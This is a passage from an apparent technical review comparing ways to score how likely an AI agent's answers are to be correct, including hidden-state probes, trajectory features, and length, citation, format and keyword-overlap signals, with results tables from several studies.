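Alves and Vermeersch used logistic regression to fit a probe to the hidden state at the last token of each answer. The model was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which is very small by current standards. They had 88,086 graded answers for fitting and held back 13,213 of them to decide when to stop fitting. The fit took less than two minutes. Of the 10,705 test answers, 98.5% came from SQuAD, which asks questions about supplied passages, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

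They compared the probe with several other scores:

- three text-only models, fitted to the same grades but given only the text of the passage, question and answer;
- the average probability of the answer's tokens;
- Laya, a model built to return a probability for a yes-or-no question;
- a judge, which was the same Gemma model asked in a separate call whether the answer was right;
- the confidence that Gemma stated along with its answer.

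| Score | AUROC | ECE before / after Platt scaling | Resolution | Released at 90% / 95% accuracy | Released at 95% accuracy, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 / 0.006 | 0.064 | 85.5% / 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-only model (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.01 | 0.06 | 73.1% / 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Answer-token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.051 | 71.8% / 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.029 | 57.3% / 0.2% | 0.0% |
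| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 / 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |

Choosing by raw ECE would have favoured the stated confidence over the probe, even though the stated confidence couldn't be used to release any answers at 90% accuracy. After Platt scaling, the probe was also the best calibrated. Its Brier score fell from 0.16, no better than always predicting the base rate, to 0.09, the lowest of all.

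Much of the probe's initial miscalibration arose because Alves and Vermeersch counted each right answer only a third as much as each wrong one when fitting it. They did this because the training data had three times as many right answers as wrong ones. The weighting divides the fitted odds by about three, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right gets a score of about 0.5. Because the odds shrink by the same factor at every score, this is the easiest kind of distortion for Platt scaling to undo.

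The probe also made better use of reviewers' time. At the 95% target, it left 38% of answers for people to check, and 43% of those were wrong. The best text-only model left 77% for review, and 24% of those were wrong.

This comparison could underrate stated confidence, since a model this small may be much worse than a large one at assessing its own answers. The text-only models are a fairer test of what grades can add, because they had the same text as the judge. They ranked answers better than the judge did (0.80 against 0.72), but no better than the token probabilities, which needed no grades. The token probabilities have to come from the answer alone, because they reached only 0.64 when averaged over everything the model wrote, including the formatting and an explanation. At least in this study, the case for fitting therefore depends heavily on the hidden state.

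Alves and Vermeersch then applied the same probe, without refitting, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.83, and beat every other score on each dataset. The fixed threshold of 0.5 transferred much less well. The error rate among released answers rose from 5% to 12%, and on one dataset of textbook questions the threshold withheld 79% of the correct answers. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers, the probe could release only a fifth of them at 95% accuracy, though no other score could release more than 0.4%.

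All six datasets still supply a passage with each question, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. A shop's AI assistant that looks things up and issues refunds differs from SQuAD much more than these datasets do.

### Reading the whole run

An agent's last answer may give little sign of what went wrong ten steps earlier. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, computes its 48 features from the full trajectory. Nearly all of them summarize the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote:

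- 19 describe how those probabilities change, such as the largest drop from one step to the next;
- 14 describe the first and last steps on their own;
- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are within and across steps;
- 5 describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and the tokens per step.

Zhang and colleagues fit a logistic regression to 48 features, with a penalty on large weights. One version of the penalty drops many features by setting their weights to zero. Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 or 20 cases per feature would require 720 to 960 graded runs, and they had at most 500 per benchmark. On all eight benchmarks, the version that dropped features had a lower Brier score than the one that kept all 48. With 100 to 400 runs from one benchmark, logistic regression also had lower error than neural networks and other more flexible models, and its error varied less.

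The benchmarks range from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to GAIA, whose tasks need planning and several tools. Zhang and colleagues used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set. On SimpleQA, HTC had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.655 for stated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, HTC had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.593 for stated confidence.

The most dramatic result was on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of extremely hard questions, where ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031 for HTC. But AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The agent was seldom right on these questions, so most of the drop in ECE must have come from learning the low base rate.

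Zhang and colleagues included rescaled token probabilities as a baseline, and these still had an ECE above 0.43 on HLE. They used temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling without the offset *b*. It divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can lower a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below. It therefore can't calibrate scores on a benchmark where nearly every answer is wrong. Ordinary Platt scaling would have been a stronger baseline because the offset can move scores below 0.5.

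Zhang and colleagues also claim that a fitted HTC score transfers to other tasks without refitting. Their own results are mixed:

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE, fitted there / transferred | AUROC, fitted there / transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 / 0.070 | 0.729 / 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 / 0.304 | 0.706 / 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 / 0.028 | 0.665 / 0.689 |
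| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 / 0.504 | 0.644 / 0.645 |

Between similar sets of factual questions, the transferred score was as good as a newly fitted one. In the last row, the score fitted on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, ranked HLE answers exactly as well as one fitted on HLE, but its probabilities were far too high. A developer could probably fix that with Platt scaling and a modest number of newly graded answers, without refitting all the weights. The GPQA score also lost some of its ability to rank answers, which no rescaling would restore.

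In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues fitted one general score on the other seven benchmarks combined and applied it to GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a score fitted on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686), and so was its Brier score (0.245 against 0.233). Giving every task a confidence of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25. The general score therefore has "the best calibration" only in the narrow sense of ECE, and it does little to tell good GAIA runs from bad ones.

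### Probes during multi-turn tasks

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compares HTC directly with probes of the hidden state. The agents worked on each task for up to ten turns, running shell commands (200 tasks), database queries (1,014) or Python code (971). Each agent used one of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The main probe averages the hidden states from the end of each action over the run, then compresses the average to 64 numbers for logistic regression. It excludes the final "submit" command, which might reveal the outcome without reflecting the quality of the work. A second method ignores the hidden state's position and measures only how far and how steadily it moves between steps.

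The main probe ranked runs better than HTC did in eight of nine combinations of model and task. With the 14-billion-parameter model, its AUROC on the three kinds of task was 0.81, 0.84 and 0.71, against 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66 for HTC. The exception was the weakest model on shell commands, where the probe scored 0.65 and HTC 0.70. That comparison rests on only about 45 successes (22.5% of 200 tasks), so the difference may be noise. The second method, based on movement, beat HTC in only five of the nine combinations.

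A probe can also give a score before the run ends. Ruan and colleagues fitted one for each of the first six rounds in a crafting game and a simulated shop, with three small models. In the first round, features that an outsider could observe, such as token probabilities and error messages, barely beat chance, while the probe was already about as good as those features became in any round. By stopping runs that the probe predicted would fail, while aiming to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded, they reduced the generated text by 25% to 60%.

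### Hard tasks and bad attempts

As Hathidara found with trained stated confidence, a score that ranks runs well may mostly be recognizing hard tasks, not bad attempts.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two software issues that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a score gives every attempt at the first issue 0.9 and every attempt at the second 0.1. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, but within each issue it is exactly 0.5, because the score can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same issue.

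In the large collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute an ordinary AUROC compare runs of different tasks or by different models. A score can therefore have a high AUROC without containing any information about the run itself. On 80,036 runs by coding agents, a fitted model that used the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 overall but 0.54 among runs of the same task by the same model. After 20 turns, the AUROC within the same task and model reached 0.65. In another collection of 67,074 runs, it stayed at about 0.50 from two turns to twenty. Early probes of the hidden state did little better.

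They also replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget to see when early stopping would raise the number of tasks solved. It would do so only if the score had an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 among attempts at the same task, and no early score came close. Spending the budget on the tasks most likely to be solved worked better than stopping early.

This is consistent with the savings that Ruan and colleagues report, because knowing that a task is hard is enough to save text by giving up on it. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to start the same task again. HTC's pooled result also probably comes partly from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. Pooled over seven benchmarks, all 48 features gave an AUROC of 0.84, and the five about the run's shape gave 0.78 on their own, but on single benchmarks the full set mostly scored between 0.62 and 0.73.

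### A composite with learned weights

A developer can keep a composite score readable and still fit its weights to graded answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, take a weighted average of several scores between 0 and 1. These include how well repeated answers agree, the lowest token probability in the answer, and verdicts from judge models. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. A search program tries different weights on graded answers and keeps those with the best AUROC, then chooses a threshold separately. It can also tune the weights and threshold together for the best F1 score.

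They tested this on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, generating 15 extra answers per question to measure agreement. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the tuned average had a higher F1 than the best single ingredient on one benchmark, tied on two and was slightly lower on three. The tuned average is still useful because the best ingredient changed from one benchmark to the next, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to pick. The lowest token probability, for instance, was excellent on one set of factual questions but near the bottom on school mathematics.

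Bouchard and Chauhan mention in a footnote that they also tried logistic regression and that most of the single ingredients outperformed it. This is odd, because logistic regression can produce the same ranking as any weighted average, and 800 graded answers should be plenty for about ten features. They give no figures, so it's hard to know what happened. One possible reason is that logistic regression can give a negative weight to an ingredient that overlaps with others, whereas the average can't. Another is that it maximizes the probability of the grades, while the search directly maximized the measure they reported.

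Whichever way the developer tunes it, the average is still not a probability, so a gate that compares costs needs Platt scaling on top.

### What the grades and the access cost

A strict accuracy target requires many graded answers, however good the score is. If the answers a gate releases are 99% accurate, the chance that *n* of them in a row are all correct is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A team that wants 95% confidence that its gate is at least 99% accurate therefore needs 299 graded answers above the threshold with no errors. If the gate releases 60% of answers, the team has to grade about 500 for the final test alone. A 98% target takes 149 error-free answers. Ruan and colleagues use the same calculation for the share of good runs that survive their early stopping, counting only successful runs towards the total.

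Grading takes more work for agents, because somebody has to run the whole task and check the result. Lin and colleagues add that grades for individual steps are often unavailable during a run. Most fitted scores for agents therefore use the final outcome as the grade for every step, including good steps in runs that later failed.

Access is a separate obstacle. A probe needs the hidden state, which vendors of commercial models don't provide, and HTC needs token probabilities, which some of them don't provide. Even with an open model, fast serving software normally discards the hidden state as soon as it has produced the next token, so the developer has to modify the software. The probe's arithmetic then takes well under a millisecond. Only the models that use text alone work with every vendor, but they released almost nothing at 95% accuracy on new datasets.

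A fitted score also goes out of date. A given position in the hidden state has no fixed meaning across models, so a new model needs a new probe. Scores built from more general features may survive the change, but their calibration can fail if the base rate moves. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem for scores applied to a new agent. If only the base rate has changed, each score can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the new base odds and dividing by the old. For example, if the assistant's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the base odds fall from 4 to 1.5. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 9 × 1.5/4 ≈ 3.4, so the corrected score is about 0.77. The shop would need only enough new grades to estimate the new accuracy.

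The base rate is usually not the only thing that changes. In their new datasets, Alves and Vermeersch found that the share of correct answers scoring above 0.5 fell from 76% to 63%, which a change in the base rate alone would not cause. They recommend that people keep reviewing some high-scoring answers after the gate goes live, both to notice such drift and to supply grades for refitting. Otherwise, the only new grades come from the answers the gate held back, which are the least informative about the answers it releases.

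Finally, a fitted score also reflects the grader's mistakes. Alves and Vermeersch's training questions had one reference answer each, so a correct answer in different words often counted as wrong, and the probe learned to score such answers low. The test questions had more reference answers and were graded more leniently. When Alves and Vermeersch regraded the same test answers against a single reference, the unchanged probe's calibration error fell by about half.

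Zhang and colleagues graded outcomes with a judge model that agreed with experts 90% to 95% of the time. A developer can't use grades like these to establish whether a gate meets a 97% target, because the judge makes more errors than the gate is allowed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* removed 19 database tasks with broken reference answers before fitting anything, which is tedious but much less work than discovering them later. Bad grades can't distort hand-set weights, but they can still distort any test of the formula that uses those weights.

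## Whether length, references, format and keyword overlap indicate correctness

Dawes's argument for rough weights holds only if the developer knows in advance whether each feature counts for or against an answer. The reasons for rewarding length, references, valid format and keyword overlap are plausible, but each holds only under certain conditions.

### A score built on checked references

The confidence score of Knafou and colleagues' film-question agent uses references much more carefully than most formulas do. The agent searches about two million passages. To use one as evidence, it has to write down a claim and quote the words that support it. Software checks that the quotation appears in the passage, and two other models check that the quotation supports the claim. The software then computes the confidence from the passages that pass both checks. It normally releases an answer only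 if the answer is backed by two such passages, or by one that supports its claim very strongly.

In its first pass, the agent answered 58 of the 64 graded questions correctly. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than chance. Of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50, 12 were right, about the same share as in the whole set.

The agent's stopping rule may be part of the cause. The agent is instructed to submit an answer as soon as two claims support it, so the answer to an easy question can rest on very few passages. The agent may read more for a hard question, which raises the score.

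The length of the agent's longest single turn of reasoning in the transcripts was a more promising signal. It tended to be greater for wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.707 for identifying them. The numbers of tool calls (0.586) and distinct queries (0.559) also tended to be higher for wrong answers, but the relationship was weaker. With only six wrong answers, the standard error of these figures is roughly 0.12, so both the 0.707 and the 0.463 could be due to chance.

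Knafou and colleagues gave an answer a confidence of 100 if its longest turn was shorter than the median, and 0 otherwise. With this rule, the single-pass HMR (the competition's measure) rose from 0.272 to 0.664. Their figures imply that 32 of the 33 answers marked 100 were right, as were 26 of the 31 marked 0. The rule therefore put five of the six errors in the group marked 0, and a random split would put at least five there about 8% of the time.

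The new scores are very poor probability estimates, since answers with a confidence of 0 were right 84% of the time. The rule's Brier score is 0.42, much worse than the 0.085 from giving every answer the base rate of 91%.

The team's best official entries ran three or four passes on each question, and each pass excluded the passages shown in earlier ones. Keeping the answer with the highest confidence gave an HMR of 0.4915, just below the 0.5 that a constant confidence of 50 would give. Another entry added up the confidence scores for each answer. On one question, a wrong answer beat the right one by 177.1 to 100 because the agent had submitted the wrong answer twice. The software had rejected the first submission for lack of evidence but still counted its 77.1 points.

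After the competition, the team tried a rule based on independent agreement. Each pass gets one vote for its last answer, or 0.35 of a vote if it got stuck and the software handed it an earlier pass's answer. The answer with the most votes wins. Its confidence is:

- 100 if at least two passes reached it on their own;
- 50 if at least two passes proposed an answer but no two reached the same one on their own;
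- 0 if only one pass proposed anything.

This raised HMR to 0.6985 and the number of correct answers from 59 to 60. Knafou and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the rules on the same 64 questions, so the improvement needs testing on new ones. The improvement also depends on only four wrong answers. If one of them had received a confidence of 100 instead of 0, HMR would have been about 0.51.

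Asking the model to review all the passes and output its own confidence score also produced 60 correct answers, but the scores for the four wrong answers averaged 82.5, and the HMR was only 0.295. In this small test, the hand-written rule did much better than the model's own scores.

Agreement also did well in a far larger test. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had eight models answer 1,171 problems eight times each. Two of the models were versions of Qwen3, which Althoubi tested both with and without written reasoning. For these two models, agreement among the eight answers had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks.

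In all ten comparisons in the same experiment, turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to be identical. For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Two passes that agree may therefore have made the same mistake, even if neither had access to the other's answer.

### Length

A formula can use the length of the answer, of the reasoning that led to it, or of a query the agent wrote. The evidence differs for each.

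In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which tested two small models on three sets of factual questions and used another model as the judge, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. The paper suggests that a model adds context to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to further ones. EverydayGPT's formula adds points for every word. One reason to do so would be that a longer answer may include more of what the agent found. The table gives the average AUROC for several scores, treating shorter answers as more likely to be right.

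| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity, from the token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy, from how much ten answers differ in meaning | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, answer length was a better indicator of correctness than a score based on token probabilities. For Llama, length was the worst of the eight scores tested, though still better than chance. The prompts asked for concise answers, so a long answer may have been a sign that the model had trouble with the question. Length would be a weaker sign of trouble for a shop assistant whose customers sometimes need detailed instructions.

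The grading method can also make length look more useful than it is. A common automatic grader, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and computes an F1 score from it. If the reference is "30 days", the best possible F1 for an answer of *n* words is 4/(*n* + 2). *The Illusion of Progress* follows earlier work in using 0.3 as the pass mark for ROUGE-L, and at that mark a correct answer of 12 or more words always fails against this reference. Any confidence score that falls with length will then seem to detect errors, even if it only tracks length.

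Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, they add noise to the AUROC and at worst pull it towards 0.5. If the mistakes and the score both depend on length, the AUROC is biased in a consistent direction, which collecting more answers won't fix.

They then compared eight scores using seven graders, four models and four datasets. Length did well under graders that measure word overlap or text similarity, but came last under judge models. Of the seven graders, the judge models agreed best with human labels, which covered 450 of the answers. Length's last place is compatible with the table above, since a score can come last and still be better than chance, as length was for Llama.

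Many confidence scores implicitly depend on answer length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token answer gets 0.90 and a 50-token answer gets 0.61. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral on one dataset when answers were graded with ROUGE-L, but only 0.584 when a judge model graded them. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the ROUGE-L AUROC to as much as 0.964, although this added no information.

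When models reason in writing, wrong answers usually follow longer reasoning than right ones, as in the film-question transcripts. On the four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning length for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for right answers, though the two groups overlapped a lot. A natural explanation is that hard problems take longer and cause more errors, so reasoning length reflects difficulty.

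How well this works depends on the kind of question. In Althoubi's test, the AUROC of output length, with shorter output counting as better, was between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because nothing in a model's output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model's accuracy is *a* and a guess is right with probability *c*. If it either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knows a share *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers. Even a perfect score can only tie the lucky guesses with the wrong answers, so its AUROC is at most

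[*K* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*] / *a*

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, which makes the limit 0.735. By the same calculation, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

Althoubi also reports that length had a lower AUROC outside MATH-500 for all eight models, by 0.08 to 0.22, and calls it the least portable signal in the study. But two of the four other benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of the drop comes from the question format. The highest AUROC of all, 0.965, came from one of the other two, a set of mathematics problems.

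The effect of length can even reverse within one model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with length to 93.3% in the third and fourth groups, then fell to 44.4% in the longest. A weighted sum with one weight for length can't represent this rise and fall. For two other models, QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy was almost the same at every length. That is hard to reconcile with Althoubi, who found length very informative on the same benchmark for both Qwen3 models (all eight models tested had an AUROC of at least 0.838), so a developer can't safely assume the effect of length from the model's name.

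Features that seem to measure something else may in fact measure length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the output of the smaller Qwen3 model, and the count had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500. Adjusting for length reduced the AUROC to 0.474. Layerup's score, which lowers confidence when the reasoning contains hedged phrases, could have the same weakness. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) similarly found that much of what one popular token-confidence filter detects is the length of the reasoning.

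There is less evidence on whether a query's length indicates its correctness. A long database query usually combines more tables and conditions, so it has more places for errors, and QueryProof, which scores database queries, gives length a negative weight. But some questions require a long query, and a short query may be wrong because it leaves out a condition.

### References

Suppose the shop's assistant says that a customer can return opened headphones within 30 days, and cites a page. The citation can fail in four ways:

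- existence: there is no such page;
- relevance: the page is about gift cards;
- support: the page is about headphones but gives 14 days;
- completeness: the page gives 30 days, but another page excludes opened headphones.

Counting citations checks none of these. Existence is the easiest for software to check. For example, Knafou and colleagues' software records a passage only if the agent has retrieved it.

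Real pages often don't support the statements that cite them. According to Knafou and colleagues, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements. This figure is too old to describe current systems, but it shows how often real pages can fail to fully support the statements that cite them.

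Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured relevance with a benchmark that lists the supporting documents for each of its 830 questions. An agent tried each question eight times. On average, its correct attempts had retrieved 94% of the listed documents and its wrong attempts 31%. Attempts that found the right documents were therefore often correct, but a shop has no list of supporting documents for a new customer's question.

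An agent can retrieve the right pages and still write the wrong answer. Knafou and colleagues' best official entry had five errors, and another team answered three of those questions correctly using only the passages that Knafou and colleagues' agent had retrieved.

Incomplete lists caused the errors that are hardest to catch. Fifteen of the 64 film questions were about a count or an age, and on four of them the agent's passes gave different numbers: 5 and 8, 8 and 18, 8,604 and 8,612, and 1 and 2. Each pass counted the items it had recorded, which were all true, but nothing in the record showed whether the list was complete. On all four questions, one pass proposed the right number, but the team's rules selected a different one.

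Stricter checks on each reference wouldn't have helped, because the problem was items that a pass hadn't recorded. The shop would have the same problem if a customer asked how many of their orders they could still return. A useful feature for such questions would have to measure how complete the search was, perhaps by checking whether another search finds new items.

### Format

One reason to include format is that a malformed answer often means something went wrong, such as the model reaching its output limit. Suppose the shop's software requires a true-or-false field for eligibility and a whole number of days. A check against this schema confirms that both fields are present and have the right type, but it accepts either 30 days or 14, whichever is correct.

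Failing the format check can therefore be much more informative than passing it. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and 10 of the 20 wrong ones are malformed. Of the 90 answers in valid format, 89% are right, only slightly more than the 80% for the whole set. Using format alone as the score would still give an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks half the wrong answers below all the right ones.

Most agent software rejects malformed answers and asks the model to try again. Once every remaining answer has a valid format, a formula that awards points for format adds the same amount to every score. Checks much stronger than format validation also let errors through. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the code fixes that had passed the projects' tests.

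A format check can also discard correct answers. On three film questions, the format check in Knafou and colleagues' software replaced a correct answer with a refusal. On two questions, the software rejected the right answer for exceeding the length limit and substituted one from an earlier pass. The revised rules use the model's last submitted answer, regardless of the format check.

Format and length can both look more informative about correctness than they are. Althoubi's grader marks a multiple-choice answer as wrong if it can't match the answer to one of the options. Some of these unmatched answers may have been right but badly expressed, yet any score that penalises bad format will get credit for giving them low confidence. The unmatched answers also tended to be long, which makes length look slightly more informative on multiple-choice questions.

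*The Illusion of Progress* found a related effect when it added five worked examples to the prompt to show the models the expected answer format. ROUGE-L and the judge model then gave more similar AUROCs for most of the scores. The paper suggests that some of the apparent improvement came from better format matching rather than better assessment of the facts.

### Keyword overlap

Keyword overlap with the question is meant to show that an answer is on topic, but an on-topic answer can still be wrong. If a customer asks whether they can return their headphones, "You can return these headphones" and "You can't return these headphones" are equally on topic, and at least one is wrong. A short correct answer such as "Yes" has no overlap with the question.

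Keyword overlap with the source is meant to show that the agent didn't invent the answer. Suppose the policy page contains the sentence "Customers may return headphones within 30 days of delivery."

| Answer | Words that also appear in the policy sentence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may not return headphones within 30 days of delivery. | 9 of 10 | No |
| Customers may return headphones within 14 days of delivery. | 8 of 9 | No |
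| You have a month to send them back. | 0 of 8 | Yes |

The two wrong answers have nearly perfect overlap, and the correct paraphrase has none. Comparing the answers with the whole page could make this worse. If the page mentions 14 days for another product, the second answer's overlap rises to 9 of 9.

Despite this weakness, overlap did very well in Kook and colleagues' study of search agents. They scored each answer by the largest share of its words found in any one document the agent retrieved. On the 830 questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.837 for DeepConf, a score based on token probabilities.

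Almost all of the signal came from numbers and names. The difference in overlap between right and wrong answers was 0.145 for tokens containing digits, 0.092 for capitalised names and 0.010 for common words. These questions usually ask for a specific, hard-to-find fact, so an agent that hasn't found the right document is unlikely to write a name or year that appears in it.

The comparison also shows that a model assigns high probabilities to tokens it copies from its input, even when it copies the wrong passage. Keyword overlap avoids this problem. Copied tokens were about 1.6 times as probable as other tokens, and in the median attempt, 93% of the content words came from retrieved documents. Most attempts at a question therefore had similarly high token probabilities.

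Kook and colleagues also compared each answer with documents retrieved for a different question. The score gap between right and wrong answers fell from 0.080 to 0.025, so ordinary words alone don't explain the original gap. When they instead used documents from another attempt at the same question, the gap stayed at 0.080. The score therefore seems to measure whether the answer's words appear in documents about the question, not whether the agent based its answer on what it had read.

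Weighting the votes of eight attempts by the overlap score instead of by DeepConf improved accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of four benchmarks and five models, and made no difference in the other two. The median gain was about two percentage points, or roughly three questions in 150. The largest gains came on questions where only one or two of the eight attempts were right. On the 122 such questions in the main experiment, the vote picked the right answer 84.4% of the time with overlap weights and 49.2% with DeepConf.

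Overlap can't detect most of the remaining errors. In the same experiment, the overlap vote chose a wrong answer on 26 questions that the agent had answered correctly at least once. In 24 of these, the wrong attempt had retrieved documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. When Kook and colleagues made the agent answer with just a name, the method did no better than DeepConf, because the score could then measure little more than whether the name appeared in a document. An answer copied from a document planted to mislead the agent would also score highly.

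An entailment check handles changed dates and negations more directly. It uses a model trained to classify whether one text follows from another, so it can reject "may not return" even though nearly all the words match. Knafou and colleagues cite *TRUE*, a 2022 comparison by Honovich and colleagues across nine datasets, in which the best entailment model had an AUROC of 0.815 and word overlap had 0.638. The datasets tested whether a text was consistent with its source, not whether it was true.

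Neither the entailment check nor the word-overlap check caught the "fava beans" error. The entailment check accepted the agent's claim because it matched the film's line. The software connected the answer to its claims only by word overlap, and both words of the answer appeared in the claim. An entailment check between the answer and the claim would probably have passed too, since the line does mention fava beans. The software didn't check whether "fava beans" alone fully answered the question.

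### Strong evidence for the wrong answer

An agent's confidence can also fit its evidence well and still be wrong when the evidence favours the wrong answer. *AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026) describes an agent that predicts how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits inside a protein. A docking program proposes up to 20 positions, called poses. Other software measures properties of each pose, such as how much of the molecule is buried in the protein and how good its contacts are. GPT-5 then picks the pose it judges best and states its confidence.

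The agent picked the best available pose for five of ten protein-molecule pairs whose true arrangements were known from crystal structures. Random choices would be expected to pick the best pose 7.7% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 2 |
| Medium-High | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |

One of the agent's high-confidence errors was its choice of pose for a molecule in the protein carbonic anhydrase 2. The chosen pose was better than the correct one on almost every measurement. It had 93.8% of its atoms buried, compared with 75.0%, and about twice the score for contact quality. It had no atoms too close to the protein, while the correct pose had two such clashes. Yet its atoms were on average 5.28 ångströms from their true positions, far outside the usual limit of 2, while the correct pose was within 0.96. The agent did not rank the correct pose in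 its top seven.

The other failures were mostly similar. In the five wrong cases, the chosen pose's contact quality averaged 1.90 standard deviations above the candidates' mean, while the correct pose's was slightly below it. In the five correct cases, the chosen pose's contact quality averaged 1.21 above the mean, so by this measure the wrong choices had stronger evidence than the correct ones.

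The agent's explanations were no better at signalling wrong choices. The weights it said it gave to each measurement generally matched how far the chosen pose stood out on that measurement. The match was about as good for wrong choices (median rank correlation 0.87) as for correct ones (0.80).

The agent also wrote slightly more reasoning when it was right, averaging 923 words compared with 824 when it was wrong, the reverse of the pattern in the film-question transcripts. This difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.095). Khiari and colleagues say that ten cases are also too few to judge the confidence levels. One more correct answer among the four high-confidence cases would have raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, the same as for the medium-confidence cases.

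## Whether fitted weights beat hand-set weights

A developer who has chosen features and graded some answers can compare hand-set and fitted weights on answers not used to set either. Very few people have done this for agents, and in the most direct comparison, the hand-set weights did better.

### QueryProof's heuristic and its replacement

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, by Morris Lee, describes QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions by querying a company's database. A language model writes the query, but fixed rules determine whether the agent answers, asks the user to clarify, or declines. Lee's benchmark has 400 questions about two invented companies. Roughly half have no correct query, mostly because they are ambiguous, need data the company doesn't have, or ask for something forbidden.

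Lee first scored QueryProof's answers with a hand-weighted heuristic, then replaced it with a logistic regression on four features: the number of joins (links between tables) in the query, the query's length, the number of attempts to repair it, and the number of issues found by the agent's checks. Lee applied both to the same 37 test answers, of which 24 were right and 13 wrong. Lower is better in every row of the table, and the last column shows the result for a constant score equal to the base rate.

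| Measure | Heuristic | Fitted score | 0.65 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.164 | 0.436 | 0.351 |
| ECE | 0.189 | 0.337 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.336 | 0.228 |

The fitted score ranked the answers worse than a random order would on average. The heuristic ranked them well, but its values were slightly worse as probabilities than the constant. Giving all 37 answers a score of 0.986 would produce an ECE of 0.337 and a Brier score of 0.34, so the fitted score was probably close to 1 for nearly every answer.

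Lee blames the training data, which included only answers to answerable questions. On those questions, the model tended to fail when queries were long and had several joins, so the regression gave length and joins negative weights. In the test, all 13 wrong answers were to questions that QueryProof shouldn't have answered, nine of them unanswerable and four ambiguous. Such questions can easily lead to simple queries. If a manager asks how many customers the company has, "customers" could mean everyone who registered or everyone who bought something. Either count may take only one short query, so the fitted score would be high whichever the agent picked.

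All 24 answers to answerable questions were right, so the test can't show whether the fitted score would have detected the kind of mistake found in its training data.

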